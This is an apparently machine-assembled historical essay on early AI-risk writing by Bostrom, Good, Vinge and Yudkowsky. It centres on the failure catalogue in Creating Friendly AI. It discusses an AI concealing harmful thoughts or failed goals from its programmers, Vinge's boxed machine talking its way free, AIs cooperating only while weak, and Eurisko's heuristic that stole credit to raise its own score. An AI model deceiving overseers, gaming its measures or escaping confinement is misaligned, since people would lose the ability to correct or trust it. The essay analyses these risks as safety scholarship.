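# Early writing on AI catastrophe, 2001 to 2008: Bostrom's existential-risk framing and the Singularity Institute's failure catalogues

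## Existential risk, Friendly AI and the people who wrote about them around 2001

The early literature on AI catastrophe is a small body of papers, web documents and book chapters, most of them from 2001 to 2008, by writers who thought that a machine far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky dominate it. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, compared AI with nuclear war, engineered viruses and asteroid impacts by severity and probability, an approach known as the existential-risk framing. Yudkowsky, who co-founded a nonprofit in 2000 to build such a machine, asked how its goals could go wrong and what design would prevent that. His characteristic work was the failure catalogue, a list of specific ways an AI's goal system could fail, usually with remedies.

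### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described the size of a risk by its scope (how many people are exposed), its intensity (how badly each of them would fare) and its probability. He sorted risks into six categories by whether their scope is personal, local or global and whether their intensity is endurable or terminal. Endurable risks include a stolen car (personal), a recession in one country (local) and the thinning of the ozone layer (global). Terminal risks include a fatal car crash (personal) and genocide (local). Existential risks are both global and terminal, with a bad outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

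The definition of existential risk excludes much that most people would call the end of the world. It leaves out a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. It also leaves out a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, although that would destroy the cities hit. Disasters of that size can still count as global catastrophic risks, a wider class that covers very large worldwide harm whether or not humanity survives.

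In another respect the definition is loose, because it doesn't require anyone to die. A world that permanently stopped far short of what it might have become would qualify, and Bostrom accepted that a permanent failure to develop advanced technology would itself be an existential disaster. He measured "potential" against "posthumanity", a society of technologically enhanced beings with much longer lives and greater mental powers. A reader who sees no great loss in people staying roughly as they are will count fewer existential risks than he did.

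Bostrom also uses a subjective notion of probability. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still called the test the first man-made existential risk because, given what was known at the time, there was some chance of disaster. On this view, something can count as a risk without any track record, as long as a reasonable person would be uncertain about it. Bostrom can therefore list a machine nobody has built alongside an asteroid, but any probability assigned to such a risk is somebody's judgement, however carefully formed.

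### The intelligence explosion and seed AI

The machine in question is a superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, fell far short of this because it could only play chess. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, credit the definition to Bostrom and note that he deliberately left open how anyone would build a superintelligence.

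The usual reason for expecting machines to far surpass human intelligence comes from the statistician I. J. Good. He described an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Its successor could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition Good did not dwell on. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build it before 2000.

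Good's argument gives a reason to think the process could start, but not that it would be fast. If each improvement were harder to find than the one before, progress might be very slow or level off, and Good's premises don't rule that out. Anyone who expects an abrupt takeover needs a further argument about speed.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, popularised the name "the Singularity" for the event. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) described it as the point past which existing models of the world stop working. John von Neumann had used the word in conversation decades earlier, though apparently about technical progress in general. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

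Vinge disagreed with Good about control. He wrote that a machine of this kind would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He considered two ways of controlling it. The first was confinement. Vinge argued that if you were locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, within a few years of your own time you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set you free. The second was to build rules into the machine's mind. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine plainly less able than an unrestricted one, so human competition would favour the more dangerous version. He thought competition would also defeat a legal ban, because the economic and military advantages were too large for everyone to forgo.

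He did say how he might be wrong. A minority of researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than was generally believed. If they were right, the hardware of 1992 could be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and the runaway might never happen.

Vinge allowed for several routes to superhuman intelligence, among them computer networks that "wake up", closer links between people and computers, and biological enhancement. Yudkowsky favored one route, a "seed AI", which is a program meant to improve itself. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a collection of quotations, includes his description of an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". "Recursive" means that the improvements feed back into the ability to improve. For example, a program that rewrites its own planning code can use the better planner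 to look for the next rewrite. In the same passage, Yudkowsky held that self-improvement would become runaway only after the program had reached significant general intelligence, so a seed AI could look unremarkable for some time.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) took as his default scenario a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and then masters advanced technology about as quickly as physics allows. This would give it, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world. He told designers to plan for a "hard takeoff", a rise to superintelligence in weeks or hours, partly as a safety margin and partly because he thought an ultrarapid takeoff was most likely. Good had not supplied an argument about speed. Yudkowsky's argument rested on how fast he expected a program to be able to revise itself, which no one could check against a working example.

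### Friendly AI, supergoals and subgoals

If one machine might end up with that much power, its goals matter a great deal. Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however capable it becomes. The capital F shows that the term refers to the AI's conduct rather than to a pleasant manner or a copy of human affection.

Yudkowsky gave the example of a planet where two political factions are fighting over which side of the road people should drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller would send cars to whichever side produces fewer accidents, and its programmers would not have to settle the question in advance. He also required that no solution depend on the AI being unintelligent or misinformed, since such a solution would fail once the AI became intelligent and well informed.

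To explain how a goal can go wrong, he distinguished supergoals, which are wanted for their own sake, from subgoals, which are wanted only because they are expected to serve a supergoal. In his everyday example, you open the car door to get in, get in to drive to work, drive to work to do your job, and do your job to make money. If you lose your keys, you might take the train instead without changing your ultimate goal. In chess, the supergoal is to win, and pieces are worth having only so far as they help. A program that valued captures for their own sake could take every piece on offer and still lose the game.

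Yudkowsky put numbers on the idea. Suppose a mind values doing action A at 23.75 and not doing it at 8.94. The net desirability of A is the difference:

23.75 − 8.94 = 14.81

Now take some event E that has an 83% chance of leading to A. E becomes a subgoal and inherits its worth from A, discounted by that chance:

0.83 × 14.81 ≈ 12.29

If a goal that A serves then loses value, so that A is worth only 19, the net figure for A drops to 10.06 and E falls with it to about 8.35, even though nobody has edited E. E's value derives from the goals above it and the beliefs connecting them, so it changes when they do. In a system that works properly, changing the facts changes the subgoals and leaves the supergoals alone. He presented this as a simplified picture, and said that people rely on vague feelings of more and less desirable rather than the decimals in his diagram.

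### Two institutes with different beginnings

Yudkowsky was 21 when *Creating Friendly AI* came out in June 2001. In early 2000 he had circulated a very different document, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which set out the technologies and efforts needed to reach smarter-than-human intelligence through a seed AI. The seed AI would enhance itself until it "can decide what to do next", wording that leaves the outcome to the AI.

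He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence that July with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The organisation, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, says its original purpose was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that Yudkowsky recognised sometime between 2000 and 2003 that such an AI's values would be a problem. But according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the mission on the institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so Friendliness was part of the official aim from early on. Safety probably began as a feature of the AI they meant to build and only gradually became the main problem. In July 2001, five weeks after *Creating Friendly AI* appeared, the institute launched a programming language called Flare to help build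 such an AI, and it dropped the project in 2003.

Burden and colleagues could not establish exactly when the institute stopped trying to speed up AI development. They report that Yudkowsky has since called most of his writing from before 2002 obsolete, which is a reason not to treat the 2001 document as a settled position. By 2025 the institute wanted AI development stopped altogether.

Bostrom was at Yale's Department of Philosophy when *Existential Risks* was published in 2002, according to a note in Oxford's archive record of the paper. The copy on his own website now gives his affiliation as Oxford University, and writers often speak of an "Oxford" school of existential risk. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study existential threats from advanced AI and other large questions about humanity's prospects. "Oxford" is a fair label for what he and his colleagues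 wrote there, but not for the 2002 paper, which gave the approach its central definition.

### Mailing lists and Foresight meetings

Bostrom, a philosopher at Yale, and Yudkowsky, who self-published a design for a benevolent machine, both belonged to a small community of transhumanists. Transhumanists hold that people can and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, and much of their discussion took place by email. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky posted *The Plan to Singularity* to three mailing lists, called Extropians, Singularitarian and transhuman. A fourth, SL4, opened in February 2000 for discussion of transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risks. Bostrom was lead author of a *Transhumanist FAQ* in 1999, and he drew on it for the account of posthumanity in his 2002 paper.

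The circle also met in person through the Foresight Institute, which was concerned with molecular nanotechnology, the construction of machines and materials atom by atom. Its chairman, K. Eric Drexler, had made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation*. In May 2000 Yudkowsky rushed out a new version of an earlier design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, in time for a Foresight gathering. In April 2001 Bostrom presented an early version of *Existential Risks* at the institute's Senior Associates Gathering in Palo Alto. That month the Singularity Institute released version 0.9 of *Creating Friendly AI*. Version 1.0, released in June, opened with praise from Drexler.

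In the 2002 paper, Bostrom cited version 0.9 in his short entry on badly programmed superintelligence, used Yudkowsky's vocabulary of supergoals and subgoals there, and thanked Brian Atkins for comments. At least on the AI entry, the influence ran from the Singularity Institute to Bostrom. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for the worry than if they had reached it separately. They also read the same books, took seriously the prospect of powerful, mature nanotechnology, and had mutual friends. Both were more optimistic than their later reputations suggest. Bostrom, like Good before him, thought it desirable to get superintelligence early, in his case because it could help with the other dangers.

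This circle could look eccentric to outsiders. The astronomer Martin Rees also worried about human extinction, but Burden and colleagues recount that in *Our Final Century* he placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe" and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture.

Yudkowsky wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 volume that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, and a few years later the two men drafted a handbook chapter together, "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011). Their closeness raises the question of whether the existential-risk framing and the failure catalogue differed in substance or described the same worry to two audiences. A second question is how each affected how seriously other people took the subject and which problems researchers chose to work on.

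## 2001: how Creating Friendly AI catalogued failures

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky proposed design changes for each failure he described, which would prevent the failure or let the machine recover from it. He labelled several of the entries "failure of Friendliness", or FoF. He did not estimate how likely an AI catastrophe was. The document is about 280 pages long and has a policy chapter that cites Bostrom, but most of it is about engineering.

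In 2001 there was no machine to test the design on, though AI systems have since behaved in ways that resemble several of the failures in the catalogue. The catalogue consists almost entirely of arguments, so its value depends on how sound they are.

### Planning for the worst machine

Yudkowsky wanted designers of Friendly AI to be "conservative" in the sense that a bridge-builder is. A conservative forecast of a toll bridge's income assumes half the expected traffic, but a conservative engineer designs the bridge for ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks.

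In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's conservative designer assumes a hard takeoff by an AI that has its own advanced nanotechnology and that nobody can forcibly constrain. A conservative forecaster might instead assume that an AI will improve slowly, need human help and have to get along with the rest of the economy, and that somebody can shut it down if it misbehaves. The designer also has to allow for buggy software, faulty hardware and programmers who have made fundamental philosophical errors. If the AI tried to hide harmful thoughts, it would probably succeed. The first version to reach superhuman intelligence must therefore contain no error that people could not undo.

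Yudkowsky argued that an AI that runs a city's traffic can endanger a few million people, while one with advanced nanotechnology could affect billions. To a strict utilitarian, a 0.1% chance of the powerful AI deserves as much attention as the certainty of the traffic controller. Yudkowsky said he was not that strict, but he thought designers should weigh stakes as well as probabilities. Bostrom's framing rests on the same idea, but Yudkowsky used it to choose which AI to design for.

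These assumptions rule out the obvious safeguards. An off switch or a locked room is useless if nobody can constrain the machine, and a list of prohibitions can contain its writers' mistakes. Yudkowsky thought programmer error "nearly certain", so he wanted a machine that would help correct the errors. He distinguished three problems: getting a particular decision right (content), building an AI that can learn what is Friendly (acquisition), and building one that wants to learn it (structure). He argued that only structure is unique to Friendly AI, because every AI project has to teach its program things. If the structure is sound, a mistake in content is a small risk, because the AI will want to know about it.

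Yudkowsky admitted that a designer can choose assumptions so severe that the problem has no solution. For example, if the program that starts to improve itself is stupid enough, he was not sure any amount of training would give it lasting goals. The catalogue is also less alarming under milder assumptions, because most of the failures it lists would be ordinary bugs if people could reliably stop and repair the machine.

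### How an action gets its value

The failures are easier to follow with the goal formula in hand. Yudkowsky described it in words, and for a finite list of outcomes it comes to this:

desirability of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (how far the outcome fulfils the supergoal) × (weight of the supergoal)

If there are several supergoals, you add up their contributions. The AI then takes whichever action has the highest total.

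Subgoals don't appear in the formula. With enough computing power, an AI could compare every possible action directly against its supergoals and would never need a subgoal. Real machines lack that power, so they break plans into parts, and a subgoal is a stored answer about which intermediate steps are worth taking. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could build a working mind from the formula alone, because he held that any form of thought simple enough to formalise mathematically is too simple to add much to intelligence. But he wanted the AI to treat the formula as the standard and its own messier workings as an approximation, so that any gap between them would count as a fault to repair.

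He also wanted Friendliness to be the only supergoal. Self-improvement, for instance, should have value only because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good later. He warned programmers who wanted the AI to concentrate on improving itself against making that a supergoal too, because the AI would then have a reason to go on improving itself even when doing so hurt people. With Friendliness alone at the top, a goal that doesn't serve it has no value to begin with, so Friendliness doesn't have to overrule harmful goals.

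### Wireheading

Wireheading is named after electrodes that directly stimulate the brain's pleasure centres. An AI system wireheads when it manipulates its own measure of success instead of achieving what the measure stands for.

Yudkowsky's first entry on it answers an objection he often heard, that any system with goals needs some code to register when it has achieved one, and that this code will end up mattering more to the system than the goals do. On this view, an AI that keeps a counter of goals achieved would conclude that its real purpose is to make the number as large as possible, and would end up using whole solar systems to store the digits.

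Yudkowsky called this a fallacy. He pointed out that the code that registers success could be a conscious judgement rather than an automatic mechanism like human pleasure. He also argued that an AI bound to confuse success with its indicator should also confuse the indicator with its belief about the indicator, and so on without end. His most important reply was that an AI considering whether to tamper with its counter would use its current supergoals to judge the future it predicts. Those supergoals would rate a future in which the counter shows a huge number and nobody is better off as bad.

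The regress argument is weak. It shows that the confusion has no principled stopping point, but a faulty system could stop anywhere. The argument about futures is much better, though it works only for an AI that already has supergoals about the outside world and treats its goal system as a means of achieving them. If the builders have made the counter the supergoal, the AI judges the future by the counter and rates tampering highly. So Yudkowsky had refuted the objection that wireheading is inevitable, though elsewhere in the document he counted the "blissed-out" AI as a possible malfunction.

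The second entry on wireheading describes a real case. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, searched for useful rules of thumb, or heuristics, and could alter its own. It gave each heuristic a score, which rose when the heuristic helped to make a valuable discovery. Lenat noticed that one new heuristic had climbed almost to the top score. He found that all it did was add its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable.

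Eurisko generated many variants, and its scoring favoured one that did nothing except collect credit. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, and Eurisko had no representation of its own purpose to check it against. Yudkowsky's argument about futures does not rule out such a failure, because it assumes a single mind that looks ahead, and the fault in Eurisko lay in one small part.

Lenat's remedy was to put some of the code where the heuristics could not change it. This would not work under Yudkowsky's assumptions, because a seed AI can eventually rewrite all of itself. The AI would instead have to understand what the scores were for. If it kept scores only to find useful heuristics, it would have a reason to delete a heuristic that scored highly but did nothing. Eurisko's failure is the best evidence in the catalogue because it was observed and its cause is known. But Eurisko was a small program,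 and Lenat found the fault by inspecting it.

### Mistakes and missed consequences

An AI could do a great deal of harm without any change in its goals. Yudkowsky called a failure a "non-malicious mistake" if the AI still wants the right thing but goes about it badly, through ignorance, a false belief or too little thought, like someone putting their shoes on before their socks. He found these mistakes the least frightening because an AI that notices one has a reason to trace the cause and prevent the whole class of errors, a reason it would lose if a failure made it stop wanting to be Friendly.

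Nobody can learn from a mistake that leaves no survivors. Yudkowsky's answer was that people take risks partly because they compete with other people who take risks, but an AI that is not yet competent could put off a dangerous action for hours, weeks or years until its abilities caught up. Vinge's point about competition applies here too, because the AI's owners may not want to wait.

Yudkowsky proposed several layers of checks to catch mistakes before they did harm. An AI about to drop a refrigerator from a third-storey window needs to know that heavy objects fall and that they injure people. It also needs to think about the action enough to connect those facts. He saw the trouble in this second requirement, because no machine can trace every consequence of everything it does. It has to decide how far ahead to look, which he called the predictive horizon. If the AI gives dropping a refrigerator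 as little thought as opening a bottle of Coke, it won't look far enough ahead to foresee hitting the person on the pavement, however Friendly it is.

The AI looks for local problems while inventing a plan. Once it has a plan, it checks whether this is the kind of action that could have large, irreversible effects and, if so, whether those effects are bad. Running the wider checks only on the finished plan saves computing power, because the AI considers many alternatives for each plan it adopts. Yudkowsky regarded this as a stopgap, because an AI that ignored safety while inventing the plan may never have considered a safer one.

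In autonomic blindness, an action escapes an AI's checks because it is made up of many small decisions. An AI might make thousands of decisions a second, each too small to deserve much thought. If a fault led it to clear one particular bit throughout its memory, a single decision to do so would trigger a check, but a million small decisions, each affecting one 64-kilobyte block, might not. Yudkowsky thought people were immune, except during something like an epileptic fit, because a person has to coordinate a limited number of motor neurons to do anything dangerous.

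He proposed sampling the small decisions at random to look for unexpected patterns, or forcing all real-world actions through a single channel where the AI inspects them one at a time. The single channel might slow the AI badly. He did not expect any AI capable of harming even one person to have this problem, but he included it because his assumptions required him to.

When an AI cannot work out the consequences of an action, it can fall back on an injunction, a rule that it applies even where the rule looks pointless. Yudkowsky's example is leaving for the airport thirty minutes early. On most days this wastes half an hour, but if you arrive thirty minutes late, you lose the ticket and perhaps the day. You would also never think to consider some causes of delay, such as twisting your ankle in the terminal. The rule is therefore worth following over many trips, even though it wastes time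 on most of them.

An ethical injunction has no exceptions, because the AI is more likely to break it wrongly than rightly. One example is a rule that the AI must never hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. A young AI might predict that its programmers would panic and rewrite it if they knew what it was thinking, but in that case they would probably be right to panic. Yet Yudkowsky could imagine cases in which a far more intelligent AI ought to conceal something. The rule therefore has to lapse at some point, but an AI that concludes it has reached that point may be malfunctioning.

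Yudkowsky suggested letting the injunction against concealment lapse once the AI had superhuman intelligence plus a healthy margin for error. He thought this was probably safe, because an AI lacks the human tendency to overrate itself, and because an AI whose goals had already failed would probably ignore its injunctions. With the second reason he conceded a serious limit of the injunction, which can stop a well-meaning AI from making a mistake but can't protect against an AI that is no longer well-meaning.

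### Subgoal stomp and the Riemann Hypothesis

In a subgoal stomp, the AI pursues a subgoal in a way that destroys what its supergoal is meant to protect. One cause is a delay in updating the subgoal after the goals above it change, so that the AI may act on an outdated value. Yudkowsky's remedy was to retrace the whole path from subgoal to supergoal just before acting, which he thought a fast machine could do easily. Another cause is a side effect that the AI failed to predict.

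The best-known example is the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe. Someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and the AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to work on it, killing everyone. Yudkowsky presented this as the sort of story a sceptic might use against any short definition of Friendliness. He replied that the story is persuasive because everyone who hears it, including the sceptic, knows that the AI has behaved badly, and that an AI that fully shared their understanding would know it too.

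The AI's behavior depends on the proof's place among its goals. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the AI has a 20% chance of finding a proof with the computers it already has, and a 99.9% chance if it converts the solar system into more computers.

In this example, the AI's only supergoal is Friendliness, with a weight of 1. If people survive, an outcome with a proof scores 10, because they would like one, and an outcome without a proof scores 0. Any outcome in which everybody is dead scores −1,000,000, with or without a proof.

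- Use existing computers: 0.2 × 10 × 1 = 2
- Convert the solar system: 1 × (−1,000,000) × 1 = −1,000,000

The AI uses the computers it has. The proof is only a subgoal here, valuable because people want it, and it would lose that value if they died.

If the proof is instead the only supergoal, with a weight of 10, an outcome scores 1 with a proof and 0 without one.

- Use existing computers: 0.2 × 1 × 10 = 2
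- Convert the solar system: 0.999 × 1 × 10 = 9.99

The AI converts the solar system without counting the resulting deaths in its calculation. Changing the weight of its only supergoal makes no difference, because a weight of a million would multiply both options' totals equally and leave their order the same.

The AI has done exactly what its supergoal requires, so this is not strictly a subgoal stomp, which requires a mistake. A stomp would occur if the AI with the Friendliness supergoal failed to notice that converting the solar system would kill anyone. It would then value conversion at 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, prefer it to the option worth 2, and kill everyone while trying to help them.

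Preventing this would not take much foresight. With these numbers, the AI rejects conversion if it gives the disaster a probability above about 8 in a million. It can badly underestimate the danger and still act safely, as long as it considers the danger at all. This is a point in favour of layered checks, which are meant to ensure that it does.

Better prediction makes the Friendly AI safer, but it only makes the AI that cares only about the proof more effective. That AI needs a different supergoal, and the hard part of supplying one is getting the AI to recognise every outcome that deserves the score of −1,000,000.

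In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It was written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This does not test the scenario, which needs an AI that values nothing but the proof and is powerful enough to dismantle planets for hardware. Claude had no such power, and it worked with a mathematician who steered the early stages. The result does bear on AI capability. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that, before the proof, people had named this problem more often than any other as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

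### Convergent subgoals and habituation

A convergent subgoal is one that serves many different supergoals, so it tends to appear without anyone designing it. Acquiring resources is the obvious example. An AI whose only goal was a proof would have a use for the solar system, and so would an AI with almost any other large goal.

Yudkowsky's discussion of friendship describes a less obvious failure. He imagined one AI that wants to build a 200-foot cheesecake and another that wants to exterminate humanity. While either AI is only about as powerful as people, it has reason to cooperate with them, because they have things it needs and could hurt it. If it were intelligent enough, it would work out the benefits of an alliance for itself. But it would lose that reason to cooperate once it could do without people. Loyalty beyond that point is not a convergent subgoal, so programmers would have to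 build it in deliberately.

Convergent subgoals aren't failures in themselves, since a Friendly AI needs hardware too. If Friendliness is the AI's only supergoal, hardware is valuable only for what it contributes to Friendliness, so the AI has no reason to keep acquiring hardware once doing so causes harm. An AI with some other supergoal doesn't have that reason to stop.

Habituation is the worry that an AI may pursue a subgoal so regularly that it develops habits and shortcuts that keep promoting the subgoal after the original reason for it has gone. People often do this. Someone who starts working long hours to support a family may still work them after the children have left home.

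Yudkowsky answers this kind of worry in his discussion of retaliation. He argued that people have an instinct to hit back because evolution could not give them a theory of deterrence and because human thought is too slow to work one out during a fight. An AI that learned that hitting back sometimes serves its supergoals could turn this into an instinct and respond about a millisecond sooner. But the instinct would also operate when hitting back did harm, and the AI would judge the change by its current supergoals. The gain in speed might be 0.01%, or perhaps 1%. He thought the AI would almost certainly not replace its reasoning with an instinct for so small a gain.

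This argument is persuasive for an AI that deliberately redesigns itself. But habits can also form as a side effect of learning, and an AI would have to notice such a habit before it could object to it. The argument also depends on the AI's hardware. Yudkowsky compared 32 processors running at 2 gigahertz with 100 trillion synapses running at 200 hertz. His AI has time to recheck its reasons because it takes many quick steps in sequence. Rechecking would be harder for a machine that worked more like a brain, with most of its answers stored in advance.

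### Letting the AI correct its goals

Better checks and better predictions help an AI serve the supergoal it has, but Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would get the supergoal itself partly wrong. His answer to wireheading was to have the AI judge every future by its present supergoals, which helps protect them against tampering. But such an AI will also tend to see any change of supergoals as a loss, even one that corrects the programmers' mistakes.

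He proposed external reference semantics to avoid this problem. The AI treats its supergoals as probabilistic guesses about something outside itself, namely what Friendliness really is. It treats what the programmers say as evidence, so if they tell it that it has misunderstood Friendliness, it has a reason to change its supergoals.

A programmer affirmation is a statement that the AI treats as evidence in this way. Programmers can also use affirmations to tell it about subgoals whose value it cannot yet see. In Yudkowsky's worked example, the AI starts out only 10% confident that curiosity leads to discoveries. Picture 100,000 possible worlds. Curiosity pays in 10,000 of them, and in 9,000 of those the programmer says so. Curiosity doesn't pay in the other 90,000, and the programmer mistakenly says that it does in only 9. If the AI hears "curiosity leads to discoveries", it must be in one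 of 9,009 worlds, and curiosity pays in 9,000 of them:

9,000 / 9,009 ≈ 99.9%

One sentence from the programmer has raised the AI's confidence from 10% to near-certainty. Almost all of this increase comes from the assumption that the programmer would hardly ever say this if it were false. If programmers said it mistakenly in 900 of the 90,000 worlds where it is false, or 1% of the time, the AI's confidence would rise only to about 91%.

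Yudkowsky therefore insisted that programmers be honest, even about how sure they are. If they say "99%" and turn out to be wrong one time in five, the AI will learn to read "99%" as 80%. He also saw that the scheme is somewhat circular, because the AI's trust in its programmers comes from what programmers have told it. It helps that the AI can test their reliability, but if it started out believing that their statements were worthless, their reassurances might never change that.

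Causal validity semantics extends the idea to errors in how the programmers built the goal system. The AI considers how it acquired a goal and whether that was legitimate. A programmer's considered decision is a valid cause, while a typing error or a short circuit of the kind that produces wireheading is an extraneous one. An AI that finds it has a supergoal because of a typing error should discard that supergoal. It can also accept a later version of itself with different supergoals if the change has a valid cause.

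This is the most ambitious part of the design and the hardest to assess. The programmers can be wrong about a great deal, as long as they give the AI a sound idea of what a valid cause is. If they get that wrong, the AI will judge their corrections by the mistaken standard. Yudkowsky meant the scheme to catch errors even in the basic architecture, but some part of the AI has to be right for the correction to start.

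### Where the numbers come from

*Creating Friendly AI* contains many decimal figures, but almost none are measurements. Yudkowsky admitted that he made up the figures in the affirmation example, though he chose their proportions deliberately. Most of his other numbers are settings that a designer could choose to get a certain behaviour.

Another calculation about curiosity makes this clear. People asked whether an AI that valued curiosity only as a subgoal would give up after a few fruitless attempts. He replied that programmers could tell it in advance that curiosity rarely pays, but pays very well when it does. Say they affirm, with 98% confidence, that curiosity leads to a discovery once in a thousand tries, and that the alternative is that it never does. A failure has a probability of 99.9% if they are right and 100% if they are wrong, so each one is very weak evidence against them.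 After n failures in a row, the odds that they were right are:

(0.98 / 0.02) × 0.999ⁿ

| Confidence remaining | Failures needed, without a single success |
|---|---|
| 97% | 416 |
| 95% | 947 |
| 90% | 1,694 |
| 10% | 6,086 |
| 1% | 8,483 |

The results depend heavily on the "once in a thousand" estimate. If the programmers had said once in a hundred, the AI's confidence would fall to 1% after 845 failures, and if they had said once in ten, after 81. Their initial confidence matters much less. If it were 50% instead of 98%, the AI would still try 4,593 times before its confidence fell to 1%.

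The same arithmetic can make an AI give up almost at once. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI with the goal of making a loud noise notices that lightning comes before thunder, so it tries flashing its monitor. It is 80% confident that flashes cause noise, and if that is true, it expects each flash to work 95% of the time. One failure cuts its confidence to about 17%. A second cuts it to about 1%, and another flash is no longer worth the small effort.

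The figure of 8,483 shows that designers could make a subgoal as persistent as a human drive, which was the point in dispute. It is not a prediction about any AI. Persistence helps only if the programmers were right. If they were wrong, the AI wastes thousands of attempts. Yudkowsky supported injunctions in the same way, with a belief that on very rare occasions they prevent an enormous disaster. Years without a disaster would barely weaken that belief, even if the disaster had never been possible.

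### Whether small errors come first

Yudkowsky also expected innocent mistakes to turn up in a logical order. He thought the programmers would meet a hundred harmless errors before one that amounted to a failure of Friendliness, several dozen ruinous crashes before an error that catastrophically damaged the AI's goals, and several dozen blatant catastrophic failures before one that nobody noticed. He concluded that if they had never seen an innocent mistake cause a catastrophic failure, they could be fairly confident that none had done so, though a footnote adds that they still couldn't relax.

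The figures are guesses, but the reasoning is sensible for a weak system, because a program that cannot model its programmers cannot deliberately hide anything from them. For example, Lenat found Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic because its score stood out.

Yudkowsky then reversed the argument to get what he called the Nightmare Scenario. In it, an infant AI makes an innocent error that flattens its whole goal system, and the programmers don't notice. At that point, the AI is intelligent enough to conceal the problem but not yet intelligent enough to find the error by examining its own code.

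This undermines the reassurance more than he allowed. The reassurance treats silence as evidence, but how strong that evidence is depends on how likely silence would be if something had gone wrong. If you think there is a 10% chance that the AI's goals have failed catastrophically, and a failure would show 95% of the time because the AI is clumsy, seeing no sign of failure lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If the AI can conceal its failures so well that only 5% would show, the chance falls only to about 9.5%. These numbers are invented too, but they follow the rule Yudkowsky used for programmer affirmations, that the strength of evidence depends on how unlikely it would be if the claim were false.

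A good record from the AI's clumsy period doesn't prove that the AI is good, because it only shows how the AI fails when it can't hide a failure. As Yudkowsky's own remarks about alliances suggest, even an AI that wants to exterminate humanity has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, so we should expect both good and bad AIs to cooperate at that stage.

His conservative assumptions also imply that a designer should not rely on small errors for warning. Under them, the designer supposes that the AI could hide harmful thoughts and could become superintelligent within weeks or hours. At that speed, the programmers might have no time to learn from several dozen catastrophes, and they might not survive the first if the AI were powerful enough.

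Yudkowsky proposed ways to make the Nightmare Scenario less likely. Programmers could make it harder for one error to destroy the whole goal system, improve error detection, and make the AI better at checking its own code. They could also work with the AI while it was still Friendly to make concealment harder for a later, corrupted version. These measures would narrow the gap between when the AI can first conceal a fault and when it can reliably find one. Nobody in 2001 knew how long that gap would be, or whether the ability to conceal would come first. If it did, programmers might get good warning from small errors for years, then stop getting any and mistake the change for progress.

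## 2002: Bostrom's ranked list of threats to humanity

Yudkowsky expected programmers to learn from many harmless errors before they met a serious one, but Bostrom was writing about disasters that leave nobody to learn from them. In the journal version of *Existential Risks*, he argued that people learned to handle epidemics, car accidents and wars largely by trial and error, which is useless against something that can happen only once. He added that people may fear extinction too little because they have never seen it, and that markets will probably supply too little prevention because it benefits everyone in the world, including those who don't pay for it. If future generations count, the loss is larger still, and how much larger depends on how heavily one discounts their welfare.

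Bostrom's grid of scope and intensity separates risks that are both global and terminal from the rest, but it puts an asteroid and a badly designed machine in the same box. To compare these existential risks, he sorted them by how the future would be lost and then ranked the risks in each group by probability.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

The group names allude to T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending "Not with a bang but a whimper". In a bang, Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate. In a crunch, people survive but never reach posthumanity, perhaps because an earlier civilisation used up the easily extracted coal and oil needed to rebuild.

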